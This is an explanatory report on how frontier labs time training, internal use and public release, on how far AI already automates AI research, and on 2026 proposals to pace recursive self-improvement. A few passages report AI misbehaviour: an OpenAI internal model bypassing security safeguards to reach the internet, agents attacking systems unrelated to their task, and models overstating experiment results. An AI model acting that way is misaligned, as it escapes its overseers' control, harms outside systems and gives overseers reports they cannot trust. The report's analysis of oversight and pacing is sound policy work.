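# Release Intervals and the Timing of Recursive Self-Improvement at Frontier AI Labs

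## Which decisions about timing do AI labs face?

Frontier AI labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For every model, they must decide when to start training it, when to let their own staff use it and when, if ever, to offer it to the public. Labs now also use their models for part of the research that produces the next models, a practice called recursive self-improvement (RSI), so they must decide how soon a new model may start work on its successor. This decision became central to the debate in 2026. Many people inside the labs fear that RSI could speed up AI development until nobody can understand or control the resulting models. Several proposed remedies are rules that set the number of days between two events in a model's development or release.

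### From pretraining to release

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a good model to follow through those events. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the long document on training, tests and risks released with it, gives dates for internal steps at the company.

Pretraining comes first and takes an enormous amount of computing power. The model predicts each next fragment in a vast collection of text, and the training program adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to improve the predictions. For Mythos Preview, the collection included pages from the public internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (data generated by existing models).

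A pretrained model can continue a text, but it makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the lab turns it into a good one by training it further on examples of good answers and rewarding it for completing tasks. At this stage, Anthropic aimed for behaviour in line with its "constitution", the company's written account of how Claude models should act. During post-training, the lab also saves snapshots, which are copies of the model at a given moment. It keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards as well, so testers can see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

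Testing overlaps with all of this. Anthropic's staff ran most of the tests on Mythos Preview. Outside groups, including government organisations, examined it for four dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, manipulation of people, and loss of human control.

The lab also decides when to begin internal deployment, which is its own use of the model, whether or not anyone outside can use it. Early results in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable, and Anthropic worried that the model might damage its computer systems. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour review of the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) before letting staff use it widely. The model passed, and staff got an early version on 24 February 2026. This version preceded the final one, so "the end of training", a phrase on which several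 proposals depend, is a less precise moment than it sounds.

Public release is the last stage, and a lab can release a model to some users and not others. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic therefore gave it only to a limited set of organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work. According to its system card, this restriction was not required by Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risk. In June the company introduced two configurations of a newer model, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for trusted partners (Anthropic, 2026).

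### Four intervals, four separate decisions

Between those events lie the gaps that a lab, or a regulator, can lengthen.

| Interval | From | To | What lengthening it delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release interval | One public release | The lab's next public release | The next jump in what the public can use |
| Time to release | End of training | Public release | Outsiders' access to this model |
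| Time to research use | End of training | First use in capabilities research | This model's help in building its successor |
| Time between training runs | One large training run | The next large training run | The successor itself |

In the third row, capabilities research means research meant to make future models more capable, as distinct from safety research. A waiting period is a rule that sets a minimum for that row.

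A lab can hold a model back without slowing down. On 7 April Anthropic extended Mythos Preview's time to release indefinitely, while the other three intervals went on as before. Staff had by then been using the model for six weeks. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that it would keep monitoring the model's contributions to Anthropic's own AI research, and that work on the next generation of general-access models was continuing. Public releases continued too. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls working through system cards for Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 before Fable 5 came out in June. The internal-external gap, the difference between the best model a lab has in-house and the best one it offers the public, grew in those months.

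A lab can decide when to use a new model in capabilities research separately from when to release it. A lab that keeps a new model out of this research for its first two weeks could still sell it to the public on day one. A lab that promised a fixed six months between public releases could still train three models in that time, using each to help build the next, and publish only the last.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic changed the timing of several steps at once. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, adopted a 14-day wait before any new frontier model may help build its successors, and delayed the full internal deployment of one model. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. News coverage tended to confuse these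 decisions. The summary of CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described the pretraining delay as a delayed release, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) correctly described it as a delay in training.

The mistake matters because the two delays affect different models. Postponing pretraining delays a model that does not exist yet and would not have been released for some time anyway. The release pause applies to models that are ready or nearly ready. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, it lasts until Anthropic has better classifiers, the filters that detect attempts at misuse. Neither measure prevents Anthropic's researchers from using a finished model to design the next one. Of the four measures, only the 14-day wait and the postponed internal deployment affect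 that use.

Regulation has mostly applied to a model's release, the only step in the timeline that outsiders can see. The legislation that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined on 30 November would apply earlier as well. According to Parekh's summary, a lab would have to assess a frontier model's risks when training starts and when internal use starts, and licensed testers or the government could block internal training as well as a release.

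### Recursive self-improvement is a range

The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea behind RSI in 1965, long before the technology existed. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, connects Good's argument to the term "recursive self-improvement," which he credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularizing.

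The term RSI now covers much more than Good's scenario. In his November essay, Amodei complains that people treat RSI as a binary when it is "a broad spectrum of activities" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). At the mild end he puts tasks that labs have given models for years, such as writing code that filters training data or making the arithmetic on the company's chips more efficient. At the other end is what he calls full RSI, in which a model builds its successor, which builds its own successor, and so on, with no human intervening or understanding. On 30 November 2026, he thought that no model could do this yet but that one might in the near future.

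Much of current practice lies between those ends. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reported in September that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, where "leading" means that the model can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. The same month, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

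Labs disagree about how much AI involvement counts as recursive self-improvement (RSI). ABC News found that some count any contribution by AI to improving models, while others count only a fully autonomous process. Their disagreements are therefore partly about definitions. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that RSI was starting to happen across the industry. Parekh describes three stages: humans do the research with AI helping, AI does most of it under supervision, and AI does all of it alone. He reserves the term for the third stage and places the field in the second, so by his definition RSI had not begun. Both descriptions fit a lab whose models do much of the research while people supervise.

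Recursive self-improvement (RSI) matters because it could speed up research. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told ABC News that research gets faster as AI takes over more of it, because AI works so much faster than people. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, was more sceptical in the same report. He said that older models have written code for newer ones for years, and that earlier attempts to have AI train and improve AI brought minor gains but no big creative leaps. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls RSI "not inevitable" but says it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

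### Why a lab never simply switches it on

RSI starts through a long series of permissions, each with its own settings, though executives and commentators often speak of "enabling" or "allowing" it as if a lab would make a single yes-or-no decision. Labs currently use one model to help build another, and at each step someone has to give the older model access to something. This gives a practical side to Salvaggio's question of what exactly the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is.

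A lab can limit how many people use a model, where it runs and what work it does. Anthropic held a 24-hour review in February before widespread use of Mythos Preview, and in the autumn it postponed a full deployment. Parekh lists restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models among the company's recent steps. During the 14-day wait, a new model may not do capabilities research, but it may do safety and security work from the start. This exception is large in practice, since Anthropic's models did much of the searching that found more than 18,000 security issues in its systems.

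A lab can also make it harder for outsiders to use its model for certain work, and decide separately whether its own researchers may use it that way. Mowshowitz notes, for example, that Anthropic put countermeasures in place with Fable 5 to stop rivals from using the model for the kind of advanced machine-learning work that frontier training needs.

The most consequential setting is probably how much of a model's work a person checks. A researcher may read every line of code the model proposes, approve only the plan, or hand over a goal and look at the result the next morning. There is no sharp boundary between these habits, and they can loosen without anyone making a decision that a board would record. Elon Musk said of his company's Grok models in March 2026 that humans were "gradually getting less and less in the loop".

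A flat ban on RSI would therefore be hard to apply, because a strict reading would forbid even a model-written script that removes duplicate web pages, while a loose reading would forbid nothing until no humans were involved in the process. A workable rule has to specify which permission it withholds, for which models and for how long, which is why the 2026 proposals use days, capability levels and shares of computing power. Any such rule also depends on models staying within the access they have. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access.

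### The debate in 2026

A well-known open letter in 2023 called for a pause in AI development. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of strong ones. On 28 July 2026 (the date given in Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. The letter proposed no interval and no number. It later had 1,171 signatures.

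Amodei, who had signed it, published his first essay on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was playing a growing part in building AI, which he said had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He used "pacing" to mean giving companies time to align and safeguard their models and outside evaluators time to confirm the work, not halting training. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if labs used the time well. The essay's three steps were outside evaluators inside each lab, coordination among democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian ones.

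In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he suggested a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days to begin with, and the experimental 14 days for Anthropic alone. Later that day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay that proposed evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

One week later, on 7 December, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the bill would limit the share of computing power that labs may spend on AI research and impose a delay before new models can take part in that research. The government could change the limits over time. SB 11, introduced the same day, would impose an outright moratorium. *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White) reports that the legislative session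 that will consider SB 27 begins in earnest on 4 January 2027.

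## How much AI research is already automated?

A rule that keeps a new model out of capabilities research for 14 or 90 days slows a lab's research only if models already do a useful share of it. By the autumn of 2026, they did. Models wrote most of the code at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and at OpenAI their combined running time was about three times the research staff's working time. It is much less clear how much sooner this work produces the next model. A lab can write eight times as much code and still wait just as long for its chips to finish an experiment, so figures on how much a lab uses AI should be kept separate from figures on how fast its models improve.

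### How much work the models do

The most detailed figures on use come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September. In it, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal, set in 2025, of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. At the start of 2026, the median member of its research organisation made modest use of coding agents, which are models that write and run code over many steps on their own. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. The agents' total running time was below the staff's working time until June, but by mid-August the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday a person put in.

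The 3.1 figure counts hours, so an agent that spends a night on a dead end adds as much to it as one that spends the same night fixing a serious bug in the training code. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) warns that the figure does not mean research moves 3.1 times faster. OpenAI also expects overall progress to lag behind its usage figures, because the tasks that agents do worst take up a growing share of researchers' time. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot since 2025, which allows more experiments whether people or agents write the code.

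OpenAI sorted the agents' output using a list of research activities from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The list runs from deciding what to work on, through building and running experiments, to reporting the results. In January the agents mostly wrote code. By August they also did a lot of technical troubleshooting and monitored training runs, while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of their output. Researchers asked each other for help less often, and one team stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. The agents still needed so much steering that "intern" seems a fair description. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a researcher had to step in at least once.

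In June, Anthropic gave a similar account of its own work. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer thought the job would have taken a person four years, but no lab would have spent that much of an engineer's time on it, so the estimate shouldn't be counted as time saved.

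In March, Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would with no AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took the claim literally, as if every employee could fit four hours of meetings, thinking and coding into each hour, and found that very unlikely. In May, METR (2026), a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in an earlier risk report. It concluded that the survey offered little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated.

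### What agents manage on their own

At each release, Anthropic gives its new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The models are now far better than people at this kind of task, where the goal is fixed and success is measured by speed.

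Anthropic's agents also did well on the less tidy AI safety question of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

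How well models choose what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%. Because Anthropic picked only moments when the researcher had gone wrong, these win rates are useful for comparing models but are weak evidence that Claude has better judgement than the staff.

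Epoch AI gave agents a harder test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). They had to come up with a training method as good as one that people had recently invented and the models had not seen. They could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results when they wrote them up, so a lab could not rely on their summaries without checking the experiments. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence that they can invent such methods.

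Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original researchers read the results and rejected both. Two questions is a very small sample, and both studies tested models that the labs have since surpassed. Still, the agents failed at deciding what is worth trying and whether a result holds up, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's own accounts would lead one to expect.

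### Anthropic: about twice the earlier pace

AI agents that fail at invention could still speed up a lab's work, because most research is not invention. Anthropic argues that ideas as big as the Transformer (the design behind current language models) arrive years apart, and that progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If so, Anthropic's models should by now be improving faster than they used to.

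In August, Anthropic's risk report said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). Anthropic had become less confident of this because its models were reaching the top of its tests. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities of public models were also becoming harder to measure. In the private version of its risk report, Anthropic was less sure that the speed-up was below two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private report's central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

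The factor of two matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy treats it as a threshold. The company crosses that threshold when overall progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

METR then had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff work at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and AI use. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024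 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate is less certain than that interval suggests. METR got anything from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 when it included other developers' models. It said the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, instead suspects a one-off jump when Anthropic moved to its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at about 1.63 times the earlier slope. METR's claim also covers only well-specified tasks, a condition that some coverage omitted, including Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

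Even if a doubling were well established, its cause would still be uncertain. Capability growth has accelerated before without automated research. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four capability measures sped up at about the time labs introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain Anthropic's acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began (estimates summarised in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica, 2026). Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

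If AI did double the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, uses a simple model in which capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If each supplied half of past growth and compute keeps growing as before, efficiency has to grow three times as fast for capability to grow twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for some uncertainty.

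The second step concerns labour. Researchers find efficiency gains by thinking and by running experiments, and Cotra gives people and experimental compute equal weight:

research output = √(labour × experimental compute)

With the same compute, doubling the output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra then adds an allowance for a faster lab using up the easy ideas sooner, and arrives at about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

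The match is weaker evidence than it looks. Cotra's ten is how much AI would have had to contribute to cause the doubling, so it cannot also be evidence that AI did cause it, and staff have overestimated their own speed-ups before. The answer also depends heavily on the starting figure, since the same two steps give a little over three if they start from METR's 1.4 instead of 2. Even so, Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) more cautiously finds it plausible that the company's July models had done so, and agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

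### OpenAI: a steep fall in loss

OpenAI has published no estimate like METR's, but it has published something that Anthropic had kept to itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which came out on 22 November, its chief scientist disclosed the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For each fragment of the text, one takes the probability that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms:

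loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(next fragment)

OpenAI tested how well its models predicted a fixed sample of its own code, where a perfect predictor would score zero. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If the scores use natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the correct fragment of code rose from about 40% at 0.91 to about 47% at 0.76.

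Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss scores over time, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Repeating the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have taken OpenAI more than three and a half years at the old rate, but takes about six months at the new one.

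The loss curve is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved very quickly in 2026, but weak evidence that AI caused the improvement. It shows dates and scores, not who or what found the improvements, and the dates fit badly with the idea that agents started the change. The median researcher was barely using agents in January, and agents did not work as many hours as the staff until June at the earliest. Most of the design work for a model released in February or March was done in 2025. Agents may well have helped to keep the loss falling later, through the summer and autumn.

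The old rate was also unusually low, which makes later progress look fast by comparison. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training and reasoning. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, uses this to explain the faster progress that followed. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March as the result of two years of research coming together at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied a backlog of ordinary human work and used computing power it already had. gw does not claim to know that this is true, only that any other explanation should have to improve on it, which seems right.

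The measurement is also open to doubt. OpenAI says its test sample is small, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how the models split text into tokens. He thinks the bend is probably real but allows that it might not be.

Loss also misses part of what makes a model capable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, who published the company's loss curve on 4 December, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, for example, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability (Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026)). The mismatch runs the other way in 2026, when OpenAI's loss breaks from its trend but two broader measures, ECI and MCI, do not, as METR researchers wrote on 5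 December. They tentatively suggest that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer output (Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026)). Until someone explains the gap, "seven times faster" should be read as describing one input to capability, not the speed of AI progress.

Staff at OpenAI think their newest models have sped up their work. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads its coding product Codex, wrote in September that GPT-6 Astra had raised productivity so much before its general release that his team scheduled some plans six months earlier. Those were product plans, though, and shipping software sooner is easier than finding a better way to train a model.

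### Google DeepMind: most of the code, no change in pace

Google DeepMind is the best evidence that using AI widely does not necessarily speed up AI research. In October it reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that its own progress had not sped up significantly. Its internal capability index kept rising at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

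Seven weeks later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, November 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). He was using the term in its broad sense, and in that sense his statement and the October one can both be true. Research tends to get harder as a field matures, so a lab might need more and more help from AI just to keep its index rising at the old rate. A lab can also release models more often without improving them any faster per month. Or things may have changed between October and late November. The measured trend behind the October statement should count for more than an executive's judgement until the lab publishes a newer measurement.

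### How much gets lost on the way

*Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026), published in March before most of these results, anticipated several of them. In it, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models have become central to building models but denies that a runaway will follow. A runaway would need a closed loop in which models keep producing better models, each generation improves by more than the last, and the process never loses efficiency. Lambert thinks friction undermines all three conditions, and he expects that in hindsight progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential.

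The first friction Lambert describes is that the research machines can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a single number, such as test loss, by trying one change after another. But a lab needs a model that improves on many measures at once, and Lambert thinks the best researchers are those who can get many ideas to work together. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. He also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that the more scientists understand about intelligence, the harder the next advance becomes.

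The later numbers shrink much as Lambert would predict, from Anthropic's models achieving a 52-fold speed-up on one narrow optimisation, to its engineers merging eight times as much code, to its models improving about twice as fast. The safety agents closed 97% of their gap, but what they found did not transfer cleanly to bigger models, which is very close to Lambert's complaint about optimising a single metric. Epoch AI's 15% and 2% also fit his view, as does Google DeepMind's steady index. His closed loop does not exist yet, since people at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

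Anthropic argues that even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, a researcher who spends all day choosing them and leaves the rest to Claude can direct far more work than before. This is true, but if machines did nine-tenths of a project instantly, the remaining tenth would still limit the speed-up to tenfold, and the supply of chips would probably keep it lower.

METR's findings are harder to reconcile with Lambert's view. A doubling in the pace of progress is a large gain to remain after friction, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Lambert predicted a year or more of rapid progress, so a fast 2026 does not refute him. Cotra's calculation also includes the slowdown he expects, because as ideas get harder to find, the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the doubled pace. Lambert and Cotra disagree about whether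 it will grow fast enough, and one year of data cannot settle that. METR compared an earlier rate of progress with a faster recent one. That increase is about as consistent with a single step up to a steeper straight line, which would fit Lambert's forecast, as with the beginning of an exponential. A second increase of similar size in 2027 would not fit his forecast.

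## Should labs keep a fixed gap between public releases?

METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as they used to. If that's right, people outside the company have about half as long to get used to each new level of capability. A lab could give them more time by setting a minimum interval between releases.

Few people have formally proposed such a rule. Amodei's essays and California's SB 27 would limit what labs do with a model in-house, but they set no minimum time between public releases. The fullest proposal is *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that borrows from nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits that took effect over several years, and the post suggests that rival labs might accept a gradual slowdown more readily than a sudden stop. The labs would agree on a minimum time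 between frontier releases and lengthen it by about two weeks after each one, up to a ceiling of perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. If an outsider raced ahead, they could shorten the interval again.

This would slow releases very gradually. A lab that starts with a six-week interval would next wait 8, 10 and then 12 weeks, so it would reach the lower ceiling after 30 weeks. It would take nine releases and 144 weeks to reach the higher ceiling of 24 weeks. If the labs signed such an agreement in January 2027, they would get there in the autumn of 2029.

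Shortly before Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. This gives officials time with each model but doesn't fix the gap between releases. A lab could comply and still release a new model every month, as long as it handed each one over early enough.

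### How often labs release now

The table uses the dates of the labs' own announcements and leaves out small and specialised models. The date for Fable 5 comes from Fortune (2026), and the date for GPT-6 Astra is the latest one consistent with posts by OpenAI's staff.

| Lab | Model | Public release | Days since the lab's previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | |
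| | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 48 |
| | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 113 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | By 5 September 2026 | Up to 268, with other GPT-5 versions in between |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | |
| | Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 87 |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 55 |
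| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 56 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 124, with Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in between |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 238 |
| | Gemini 4 | By October 2026 | About 11 months, with Gemini 3.1 Pro in between |

On average, Anthropic's five releases in 2025 came 68 days apart, and the next four, ending with Fable 5, came 49 days apart. A 12-week (84-day) minimum would return the company to roughly the interval it kept in the spring of 2025.

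The effect of a rule would depend heavily on which releases it counted. OpenAI went 29 days between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but about 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. A 24-week minimum that applied only to new generations would not have required OpenAI to change anything. The LessWrong proposal would count the first public deployment of any model above an agreed level of capability or computing power, and ignore patches and minor updates. The proposal's main attraction is that anyone can check release dates, but somebody would still have to measure capability to decide which releases count.

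In *The Release Clock* (July 2026), Segreto argues that shorter release intervals are a sign of faster progress only if the jump in capability at each release stays as large as before. A lab could ship a tiny improvement every week without progressing much faster.

### What the extra time could do

More time between releases could help the people who deal with each model. Every software flaw that Mythos Preview could exploit, for example, needs a fix that users have to install. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, worries that defenders will still be dealing with Mythos when someone publishes an equally strong open-source model. He also points out that lawmakers struggle when passing a bill takes longer than a model generation. He thinks slower progress could even serve the AI industry's interests, since a frightened government might otherwise impose much harsher controls.

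A longer release interval would provide only some of this time. Software maintainers need access to a dangerous model before attackers get it, which means before its public release. A six-month wait after that release would come too late to prevent the first attacks, but it would give maintainers time to finish repairs before a stronger model arrives. Safety testers might not get any more time, because a lab could keep training until the last day of the interval and release the model with no more testing than before. Lawmakers and the public would benefit more directly, because they mostly respond to models they can already see.

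Competition gives labs a reason to cut this time short. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preliminary paper by Qi from March 2026, models firms whose AI improves the longer they work on it but who gain by releasing before their rivals. A premature release harms society, and the firm responsible bears only part of that harm. The firms therefore release earlier than would be best for everyone. In this model, a minimum quality standard can produce the best outcome, but a mandatory delay lowers the quality of the AI that firms deploy. The model simplifies the market, so it cannot show how OpenAI or Google would behave. But a minimum release interval could well create a similar incentive to hurry, since a lab would have to release its current model before the waiting period for its next one could begin.

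OpenAI used to argue for frequent small releases. In 2019 it released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes, from smallest to largest, between February and November, while watching for misuse. Sam Altman argued more generally in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, and that a lab learns things from real use that it could not have predicted. On this view, the danger is a sudden jump, which a long gap between releases makes more likely. The argument assumes that labs release what they have soon after building it, an assumption that became much weaker in 2026.

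### Bigger steps and a wider gap

A little arithmetic shows how spacing can work against its own purpose. Suppose that a lab's best internal model gains g points a month on some capability scale and that the lab releases a model every T months. On the day it comes out, each public model is already L months behind the best internal one. Then:

step at each release = g × T

average internal-external gap = g × (L + T/2)

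The second formula follows from how the gap changes between releases. On release day, the gap is gL. The public model then stays the same while the internal one improves, so the gap grows to g(L + T) just before the next release. The average gap is halfway between these two values.

With L at one month, the results are:

| Points gained a month (g) | Months between releases (T) | Step | Gap on release day | Gap just before the next release | Average gap |
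|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 14 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

Moving from a release every two months to one every six triples the size of each step, from 4 points to 12, and doubles the average gap from 4 points to 8. Progress inside the lab doesn't slow, so the public still gets 24 points a year, but in two steps instead of six.

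In the third row, research speeds up but the release schedule stays the same. Doubling g doubles the average gap, just as tripling the interval did. So a lab that kept the same schedule through a year of faster progress would widen the gap without deciding to.

Each extra month that a lab holds back a finished model (L) adds g points to the average gap, twice as much as each extra month between releases (T). Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview 105 days before the public got Fable 5, a model of the same class, so L was at most about 3.5 months. With releases 49 days apart, the average gap is at most about 4.3 months of progress, of which the release interval accounts for 0.8 months.

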